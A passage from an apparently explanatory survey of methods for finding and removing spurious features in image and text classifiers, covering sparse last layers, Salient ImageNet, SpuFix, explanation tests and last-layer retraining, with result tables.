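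minimise over β, β₀: (1/2N)·‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ·[(1 − α)/2·‖β‖₂² + α·‖β‖₁]

X holds the feature vectors of the N training examples, with every feature rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and β holds the weights. For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The term ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. At each fitting step, it pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at exactly zero, so only features that reduce the loss enough keep a nonzero weight. The term ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks large weights more than small ones and makes strongly correlated features enter the model together.

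The strength λ starts at a value that sets every weight to zero and falls in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. The resulting series of last layers, from empty to dense, is the regularisation path. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer on the path whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. In the table, the "heaviest" features are those with the largest weights, ten for the image models and five for the text models.

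| Test accuracy (%) | Dense, all features | Dense, heaviest only | Dense, without heaviest | Sparse, all features | Sparse, heaviest only | Sparse, without heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film review sentiment, BERT | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
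| Toxic comments, BERT | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to stay within two points of the dense layer. The largest loss was 5.9 points on Places-10, a dataset with ten kinds of scene. A classifier for insulting comments improved from 72.7% to 77.1%.

The sentiment row shows a problem with inspecting ordinary last layers. The dense layer's five heaviest features alone gave 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the layer did just as well without them, so rejecting all five after inspection would have changed almost nothing. The other features evidently carry the same information, and a spurious cue could be spread across many features in the same way.

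The refit uses only the ordinary training data, so it can keep a spurious feature that predicts the label well. External feedback comes afterwards, when people look at the remaining features.

### What people found in the sparse layers

Wong and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps people understand a model. They showed workers five features that a network used for an unnamed ImageNet class, each with its weight and a synthetic picture that strongly activates the neuron. The workers picked which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability for that class. Five workers did each of 2,000 tasks, half for the dense layer and half for the sparse one. They picked correctly in 63.0% of the sparse tasks and 35.6% of the dense ones, where guessing gives 33.3%. The advantage also held when the right answer was a photograph from another class, at 57.3% against 30.6%, so it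 did not come only from recognising the object. The network was adversarially trained, on images altered to mislead it, which tends to make features easier to picture, so people might do worse with an ordinary network.

In a second study, Wong and colleagues looked for spurious correlations in an ordinary ResNet-50. They took 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature in the dense layer, and another 1,000 for the sparse layer. Workers saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most, described any common pattern and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They could name a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, and judged a smaller fraction of those patterns to be spurious. The spurious patterns included chain-link fences for the class "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited a fence or water into photographs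 of other things, the sparse classifier changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and in some cases the dense one did too. Singla and Feizi later asked crowd workers a similar question about ImageNet features on a larger scale.

The most telling result comes from Toxic-BERT, a toxic comment classifier known to treat mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In its sparse version, these identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. They made up only 7.5% in the ten heaviest features of the dense version, so the same bias was much harder to see. Debiased-BERT was trained to remove the bias. Its sparse version no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity.

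Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences that the sparse model had classified correctly. The prediction flipped to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. It also flipped for 62.2% with the original dense model, so the refit had revealed an existing fault. But the change in score may often be small. In the three examples they print, the score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5.

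*UNMASK* (2026) automates this kind of check for text, without human annotation. It proposes surface patterns as logical rules, removes each pattern from texts while preserving the meaning that determines the label, and tests whether the model's prediction changes. On a sentiment task, none of the proposed patterns passed this test, and training the model to ignore them did not help. So a pattern can correlate with the label without the model using it.

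### Does one feature have one meaning?

Both FIND and the sparse layers rely on a person being able to work out what a feature responds to from the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They asked two annotators to look for a common pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 cases, compared with 4 of 29 when the sentences were drawn at random. But the pattern depended on where the sentences came from. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question website were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

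This matters for FIND, whose word clouds come from the training texts. They show a reviewer what a feature responds to in those texts, but the feature may respond to something else in new texts, where the correction is supposed to help. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in feature space, which mix all the neurons, and found patterns in 27 of 33 cases. By this test, single neurons are no more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of them. But the BERT model had not been trained for any classification task, and networks trained for one may have neurons with more stable meanings.

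*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why some neurons represent several features and others only one. In its toy model, a network with limited space does best by representing the most important features separately, letting less important ones share neurons, and ignoring the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar mixture in transformers such as BERT, where most neurons respond to several unrelated things but some in the same layer respond to only one. If this carries over to classifiers, a spurious cue that predicts the label very well may get its own neuron, which a person can find and switch off, while a weaker cue is more likely to share one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) later addressed shared neurons by looking for meaningful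 directions instead.

Evidence from ImageNet is more favourable to single neurons. Wong and colleagues could correct 26% of the errors (5,673 images) made by the adversarially trained network with its sparse layer by setting a single feature to zero for each image. Workers who did not know the classes said that this feature's pattern was present in 70.7% of the images they saw, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. So the neuron had usually responded to something that people could also see. But choosing which feature to switch off required the correct label, so the method explains errors without providing a way to prevent them. Switching off the same feature for all images could cause new errors.

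### Rejecting a feature that also carries core information

Suppose a network predicts "waterbird" when the waterbird score is positive. One neuron adds 1.5 to the score for webbed feet and 1 for a water background, and the other features together subtract 0.5. A waterbird on land then scores 1, which is correct, and a landbird on water scores 0.5, which is an error. With the neuron switched off, both score −0.5, so the network classifies the landbird correctly but misclassifies the waterbird. Retraining the last layer can fix this only if other features also respond to the bird.

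Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran into this problem when they used FIND to reduce gender bias. One task was to tell biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, where classifiers often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The other was to detect abusive messages in the Waseem dataset, where classifiers tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. For each type of error, they measured how far the rates for texts about men and texts about women were from the overall rate, and added the two gaps, so a total of zero means no bias.

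Many features responded to both gender and the task, in phrases such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". The workers usually kept these features because they were relevant to a class, despite instructions not to count gender as evidence. One annotator then went through all the word clouds again and rejected every feature with prominent gendered words, whatever else it detected.

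| | Features disabled (of 30) | Macro F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, workers' choice | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, strict rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive messages, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive messages, workers' choice | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
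| Abusive messages, strict rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the strict rule left much less bias than the workers' choice, with almost no further loss of accuracy. The remaining features evidently still held enough information about the occupation. On the abusive messages, the workers' choice widened the false-positive gap. One likely reason is that the workers removed other features but kept the mixed ones, which could then gain weight when the last layer was retuned on the same biased data.

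The strict rule also removed the abuse classifier's mixed features, which made it worse at detecting abuse. F1 on the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614, while the two gaps shrank by only about as much as they varied between networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that a feature is hard to disable when some of its patterns are useful and others harmful. They suggest combining FIND with text representations trained to keep different kinds of information in separate features.

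## Labelling ImageNet features as core or spurious, from 2021

Wong and colleagues could ask people about a handful of features per class because their sparse last layer had dropped the rest. Singla and Feizi kept a dense last layer and ranked its features instead. For class i and neural feature j of a ResNet-50, they computed:

importance_ij = W_ij · mean of h_j(x)

The mean is over the training images that the network assigns to class i, so the importance is the average contribution of feature j to that class's logit. For each class, crowd workers then judged the five most important of the 2,048 features.

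Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained, or "robust", network, as Wong and colleagues did in their first study, because people have to judge its neurons from pictures. When an algorithm alters a photograph to raise the activation of a neuron in an ordinary network, the change usually looks like faint noise. In a robust network, the same procedure adds something people can recognise, such as wires, but robust networks are less accurate. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured an accuracy of 57.9% on ImageNet for Singla and Feizi's network and 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

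Workers saw three kinds of picture for each feature:

- the five images assigned to the class that activate the feature most
- a heat map on each image, showing where the feature is active
- a "feature attack" on each image, meaning a copy altered to activate the feature even more

The heat maps and feature attacks help when the images have several things in common. In one example, all five images show ground, water and sky, but the heat maps cover only the ground. In another, the heat map covers both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack strengthens the wires.

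A second panel described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each class-feature pair, and the pair counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

### How many features were spurious

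The first study covered 232 classes, selected because several networks did especially well or badly on them. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they judged all five features to be spurious. Features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need to examine more than five features per class.

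Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to the other 768 classes. They report 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. (The counts they give for the two rounds, 160 and 468, add up to 628.)

Each label applies to a neuron paired with a class, so the same neuron can be spurious for one class and core for another. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". FIND disables a feature for every class at once, so disabling this neuron would also remove evidence needed to recognize volcanoes.

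Each label was based on only five images, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels held for more. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 training images of the class that activate the feature most, about 5% of the class. Workers compared the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers said the heat maps highlighted the same attribute in both sets. When Singla and colleagues widened the check to 260 images per pair, 96.5% of the core pairs passed but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The heat maps can therefore serve as approximate masks for core and spurious regions in a very large number of images, though the spurious masks are less reliable.

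### Adding noise to core and spurious regions

With these masks, Singla and Feizi could test any network, including ordinary ones. They added random noise z to an image x in proportion to its mask m, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

If a network does not use a region of an image, adding noise there should not affect its predictions. Noise was used instead of blacking the region out because black patches are rare in training images, and networks might fail on them for that reason alone. At σ = 0.25, people can still easily recognise the contents of the image.

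An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. Averaged over the classes, however, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. All the images came from ImageNet's training set, which the networks had learned from, so the accuracies without noise are higher than they would be on new images.

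The averages also compared different sets of images, since only some images have a spurious mask. Singla and colleagues corrected this by using only images with a core mask, which they enlarged to cover more of the object, and treating everything outside it as non-core. Core accuracy is then the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise inside it. They combined the two into a measure called relative core sensitivity (RCS):

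RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here ā is the average of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If ā is 0.3, the gap is largest when the accuracies are 0.6 and 0. If ā is 0.8, it is largest when they are 1 and 0.6. Without this correction, a network that tolerates noise well would seem to rely little on core features because both of its accuracies are high.

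Across 42 pretrained networks, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Transformers from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had the lowest RCS when used without further training on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict core accuracy. For example, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points in clean accuracy but 9.23 points in core accuracy.

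### Training with the masks

Core Risk Minimization, or CoRM, uses the same kind of noise during training. With c as the core mask, it looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss on images with noise everywhere else:

minimise over θ: average of ℓ(θ; x + z ⊙ (1 − c), y)

If no mask is available, c is set to 1 everywhere and the objective becomes ordinary ERM. Singla and colleagues wanted this fallback because a spurious feature can be useful when the core ones are hidden. For example, a bright flame may hide a matchstick but is still evidence that one is there.

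In practice, they drew one sample of noise per image and left the noise out of about half the training batches, because otherwise the networks did worse on clean images. They also tried a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the non-core pixels. Ross and colleagues had used nearly the same penalty with masks made for individual examples, but here the masks come from labelled neurons, so one judgement covers many images.

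The table shows the results for ResNet-50s trained from scratch and tested on images kept out of training, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Core accuracy (%) | Spurious accuracy (%) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 0.633 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 | 0.759 |

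Using both methods raised core accuracy by nearly 12 points with no loss of clean accuracy. Part of this gain may arise only because the test adds the same kind of noise in the same places as the training. The gradient penalty, which adds no noise, raised core accuracy by 2.4 points on its own. The fall in spurious accuracy is harder to explain by training on similar noise, but it is about as large as the variation between runs.

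### Sorting real photographs by their spurious features

A noisy background is still an unnatural one. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the labelled neurons to find real photographs in which the spurious cue is weak or missing. They define the spuriosity of an image x in class c as:

spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious features j of class c of (h_j(x) − μ_jc)/σ_jc

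Here h_j(x) is the activation in the robust network, and μ_jc and σ_jc are its mean and standard deviation over the class. An otter image has high spuriosity if the otter is in rippling water and low spuriosity if it is on land. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-spuriosity validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

All 89 networks that Wang and colleagues tested had a positive average gap over the 357 classes, generally 10 to 30 points. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks. Networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. This supports using one robust network to find spurious features for all the others. Most of these networks were trained on the same photographs and seem to have learned many of the same cues.

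The two tests gave conflicting results for CLIP. In the noise test, its transformers seemed to depend most on non-core regions. On real photographs, CLIP did better on low-spuriosity images than its accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. (The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* states the reverse, but the results and a footnote show that CLIP was unusually robust.) The difference may arise because a network can be sensitive to noise in the background without needing any particular object there.

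The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, meaning networks did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-spuriosity images. The spurious cue is the body of a car, which is core for several other classes, so the networks may name the car instead of the wheel. Of all the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity validation images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. Many of these errors therefore come from photographs whose single ImageNet label is questionable.

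To reduce the gaps, Wang and colleagues retuned only the last layer, citing Kirichenko and colleagues' evidence that the features are already good enough. They used the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes, about 3% of ImageNet, and stopped once the gap was below 5 points. Across five networks, this reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random images per class, or on images that the network had misclassified, did not close the gap. But they used the same neurons to select the tuning images and the test images, so the result only shows that the networks relied less on the cues that people had already labelled.

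The method also works on other datasets without new adversarial training. Wang and colleagues kept the features of the robust ImageNet network, fitted a new last layer for the new task and inspected the features most important to it. On Waterbirds, they found features that respond only to the background. The waterbirds that activate these features least are those on land. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, they found that the class "male" depended on a suit and tie and the class "female" on the colour pink.

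### Components in place of neurons

Ranking neurons by their average contribution can miss a cue that is strong but rare. Suppose one neuron responds to the beak and so adds 0.5 to the hummingbird logit in every hummingbird photograph. Another adds 2 in the 15% of those photographs that show a bird feeder, and nothing in the rest. The second neuron ranks lower because its average contribution is only 0.3, even though it adds four times as much as the first when a feeder is present. However, its contribution has a variance of 0.51, compared with 0 for the first neuron.

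Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked at how the contributions vary within a class. For class i, let ψ_i(x) be the vector whose entries are the contributions W_ij·h_j(x). Principal component analysis (PCA) takes these vectors for all training images of the class and finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The vectors vary most along v₁, then along v₂, and so on down the list. The contribution of component l to the logit is:

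α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨v_l, ψ_i(x) − ψ̄_i⟩

Here ψ̄_i is the class average, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The α_l add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant:

logit_i(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

A component can combine many neurons, so it can capture a cue spread across them. It may also capture more than one cue, because perpendicular directions can still mix core and spurious information.

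Neuhaus and colleagues used their own robust ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components that vary most, an algorithm started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise α_l. They kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for the class. Starting from grey matters because a feature attack on a photograph can only strengthen what may already be in it. If the algorithm draws a bird feeder without a bird and the network still assigns a high probability to hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the prediction on its own.

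A machine learning researcher inspected the ten components for every ImageNet class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A component counted as spurious only if the computed picture, the five most activating training images and their heat maps all pointed to something other than the object. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and 322, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. By comparison, the labels for Salient ImageNet required 25,000 answers from crowd workers.

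Neuhaus and colleagues found fewer spurious features than the crowd workers because their criterion was stricter, but they also found new ones, including bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike". They selected 100 of their classes for a test set, and Salient ImageNet had reported no spurious features for 46 of these.

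This comparison is not quite fair to the earlier method, because Neuhaus and colleagues used a different network and inspected ten components instead of five neurons. So they also computed the top five components for Singla and Feizi's network. For "hummingbird", one of the five components showed the bird feeder, while the top five neurons all showed similar pictures and missed it. But neither method finds every spurious feature. Salient ImageNet reports spurious features in at least 124 classes where Neuhaus and colleagues report none, although some of those features may be harmless.

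### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

To confirm that the features are harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs of OpenImages for ones that show the spurious feature without the object. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree on each photograph, and at least two of four networks had to misclassify it as that class. Some of the photographs show an object from another ImageNet class, such as bees on a feeder, which the networks classify as a hummingbird.

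The score for each class is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, that is the probability that a network assigns a higher class probability to a random real photograph of the class than to a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. The spurious-feature photographs had to fool two networks to be included, so the score measures performance on difficult cases, not how often a bird feeder fools networks in general.

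SpuFix removes the spurious components from the logit of their class:

new logit_i(x) = logit_i(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

The sum covers only the components labelled spurious for class i. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a bee on a feeder a logit of 9 for "hummingbird", 3 of which comes from the feeder component, and a logit of 7 for "bee". After the subtraction, the "hummingbird" logit is 6 and the network predicts "bee". The subtraction leaves negative contributions in place and does not change the logits of other classes.

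Other networks have different neurons, so SpuFix has to find a matching direction in each. It looks at how α_l varies over the training images of the class in the robust network, and then finds the direction in the new network's contribution vectors that varies with it most closely:

b_l ∝ Σ_s (ψ̃_i(x_s) − mean of ψ̃_i) · α_l(x_s)

Here ψ̃_i is the contribution vector of the new network, and s runs over the training images of class i. SpuFix then removes the positive contribution along b_l. If a class has several spurious components, a least-squares fit first divides the contribution among their directions, which may overlap. Applied to the original network, this procedure recovers the original components exactly. It requires no retraining or new labels.

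| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%), before → after | Mean AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the components | 57.4 → 56.8 | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | 57.9 → 57.2 | 0.651 → 0.764 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 → 82.8 | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 → 84.8 | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 → 87.0 | 0.910 → 0.913 |

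SpuFix closed 36% of the distance to a perfect score for the network in which the components were found, but only 8% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-L. The matched directions seem to capture only part of what the ordinary networks use. Most ordinary networks lost no more than 0.1 points of accuracy after the correction, though two ResNet-50s pretrained on larger collections lost 0.4. The robust network lost 0.6 points, which may be a good sign. For classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often outside the cropped test image, so the network had been getting the right answer from the surroundings.

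More varied training data helped more than SpuFix. A ViT-B transformer scored 0.850 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.917 when first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the dataset. SpuFix raised the first score by only 0.009. Bird feeders and eucalyptus are classes of their own in ImageNet-21k, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing them from hummingbirds and koalas.

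### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

All these methods depend on a person noticing the spurious cue in a picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can do this without knowing what to look for. They planted a cue in the training images of one class, so they knew the right answer. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The models classified hand X-rays by age group, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis and dogs by breed.

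To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue. It counted as normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

They tested three types of explanation. Heat maps show which pixels affect the prediction. Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Training-image rankings list the examples that most influenced a prediction. For the heat maps, they used a visual similarity score that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

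| Heat maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious against normal network, both on images without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heat maps can confirm a known cue. The second shows that they also highlight the tag, though less strongly, when the network doesn't use it. In the third row, the cue is unknown and absent from the inspected images. Guided backpropagation then gives very similar heat maps for the two networks. The other three methods give fairly different ones, but a person who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only when the user tested for them by name. Heat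 maps and concept scores both worked poorly for the blur, even when the user knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. For the spurious network, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. Each type of explanation lowered it to 3, except that people who saw concept scores and had been told about possible cues rejected the network, with a median of 2. People who saw training-image rankings also gave the normal network a median of 3, so their doubt was not specific to the faulty one.

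Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that existing evaluations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. They also compared explanations of spurious and normal networks using a measure that applies to every type of explanation.

Two differences limit what the test by Adebayo and colleagues implies for feature labelling. First, people in their study could see the tag in a heat map only if they chose an image that contained it. Feature labelling shows people the images that most activate a neuron, so they see tagged images without having to choose them, as long as one of the top-ranked neurons responds to the tag. Second, Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, not robust ones, and they suggest this might explain some of their surprising results.

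The labelling studies on ImageNet do not show how many spurious features people miss, because nobody knows how many there are. In 46 classes, only Neuhaus and colleagues found a spurious feature, which suggests that people miss a considerable number. The background features that Wang and colleagues found on Waterbirds are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers already know that the background is the spurious attribute in that dataset.

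The difficulty with blur probably carries over more directly. It resembles the limit that Singla and Feizi concede for gender and race, which have no location of their own in an image. For example, when Wang and colleagues inspected features for hair colour in CelebA, some heat maps covered the face instead of the hair, but they did not show which property of the face mattered. Wang and colleagues suspected skin colour only after comparing the images that activated a feature most with those that activated it least. Everyone in the first set appeared to be of one race, and everyone in the second set of another.

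## Retraining only the last layer, from 2022

Switching off spurious features helps only if the network has also learned core features it can use instead. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave reasons to doubt that networks learn them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, they found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. If the core features are missing from the feature vector h(x), no choice of last-layer weights can recover them, and the whole network needs retraining. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the core features are often present in h(x) even when the network's predictions don't depend on them, and that fitting a new last layer can be enough to use them.

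### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece because all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate in five bands. The researchers trained networks on artificial data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, any one of which was enough for 100% accuracy.

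To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features across the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the 5-slab features left its logits almost unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the harder features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear one was missing from the data. The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. When a noisy linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy and 7-slab features allowed 100%, the networks still did not use the slab features and scored about 95%.

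The same happened with images that had an MNIST digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, relied only on the digit, although a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues hypothesised that spurious features such as backgrounds tend to be simple, which would explain why networks depend on them so heavily. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed the bias.

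They also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer. The data have d inputs, of which one is a linear feature, one a 3-slab feature and the rest noise. After a few training steps, a hidden neuron's weight on the linear feature is roughly √d times its weight on the 3-slab feature. The weight on the 3-slab feature has hardly moved from its random starting value.

Unlike the proof, the experiments measured only the networks' outputs. A feature can be present in h(x) but have little or no effect on the output, for example because the last layer gives it almost no weight.

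### Birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues first looked for ignored core features on Waterbirds. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of the dataset in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had their usual background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey (%) |
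|---|---|---|
| 50% on the usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row had no waterbirds on land in its training data, but it still recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had features for the bird, but a conflicting background could override them. A bird can also override a background. In the reversed task described earlier, where the network classifies the background, a network trained with the 100% correlation did about as badly on ordinary images but reached 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

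The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned any link between backgrounds and birds, yet it lost 20 points on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore hurt performance even without a spurious correlation.

A more serious limitation is that the bird features may come from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to the features of an ImageNet network without first training that network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they instead trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, it was 6.9% with the original last layer and 53.9% with a new one. The Waterbirds results are therefore weak evidence about which features ordinary training would learn from a biased dataset alone.

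### Decoding the ignored half of an image

The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem by training a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights. As in the test by Shah and colleagues, each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the simple, spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top half agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. In the test set, all four combinations of top and bottom were equally common.

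At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A black area looks more like a 1 than a 0, so blacking out the top half may still affect the prediction and cannot show for certain whether the network has learned the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a linear probe. They froze the network, trained a logistic regression to predict the label from h(x) on held-out images with balanced groups, and measured its worst-group accuracy on the test set.

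At 95% and 99%, the probes did nearly as well as networks trained on the bottom half alone, in all three versions. At 100%, they still did well on digits and clothes, but not on cars and trucks.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top half of each image, so it never saw the core feature, then fitted the same kind of probe to complete images. The probe reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, the last not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Features for telling 0 from 1 evidently also separate most coats from dresses. When the network was trained on full images with a 100% correlation, the probe reached 99% on digits but did only about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles. So at a perfect correlation, only the digit results are evidence that the network learned more about the core feature than it would have by accident.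 At correlations of 95% and 99%, the probes beat the control in every version.

The few exceptions in the training data may lead a network to learn the core features, since it cannot fit those examples using the top half alone. But exceptions are not always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on ColorMNIST, where each of five classes of digits has its own colour. When class and colour were perfectly correlated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 77.3%. At a correlation of 95%, retraining raised it from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without any correlation.

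These results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who had tested only perfect correlations. Later theory still supports the pessimistic view for small networks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, objected that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, chosen because features are easy to define in them. They gave a general definition of features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained with ERM. It shows that the alignment of each neuron's weights with the spurious feature grows quickly, while their alignment with the core feature barely changes.

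DFR could do little with such a network. But the networks in these proofs are much shallower than a ResNet, and a weak response can still be decoded if the noise is low enough. A probe can test whether a particular network has learned its core features.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

DFR turns the probe into the final classifier. It has five steps:

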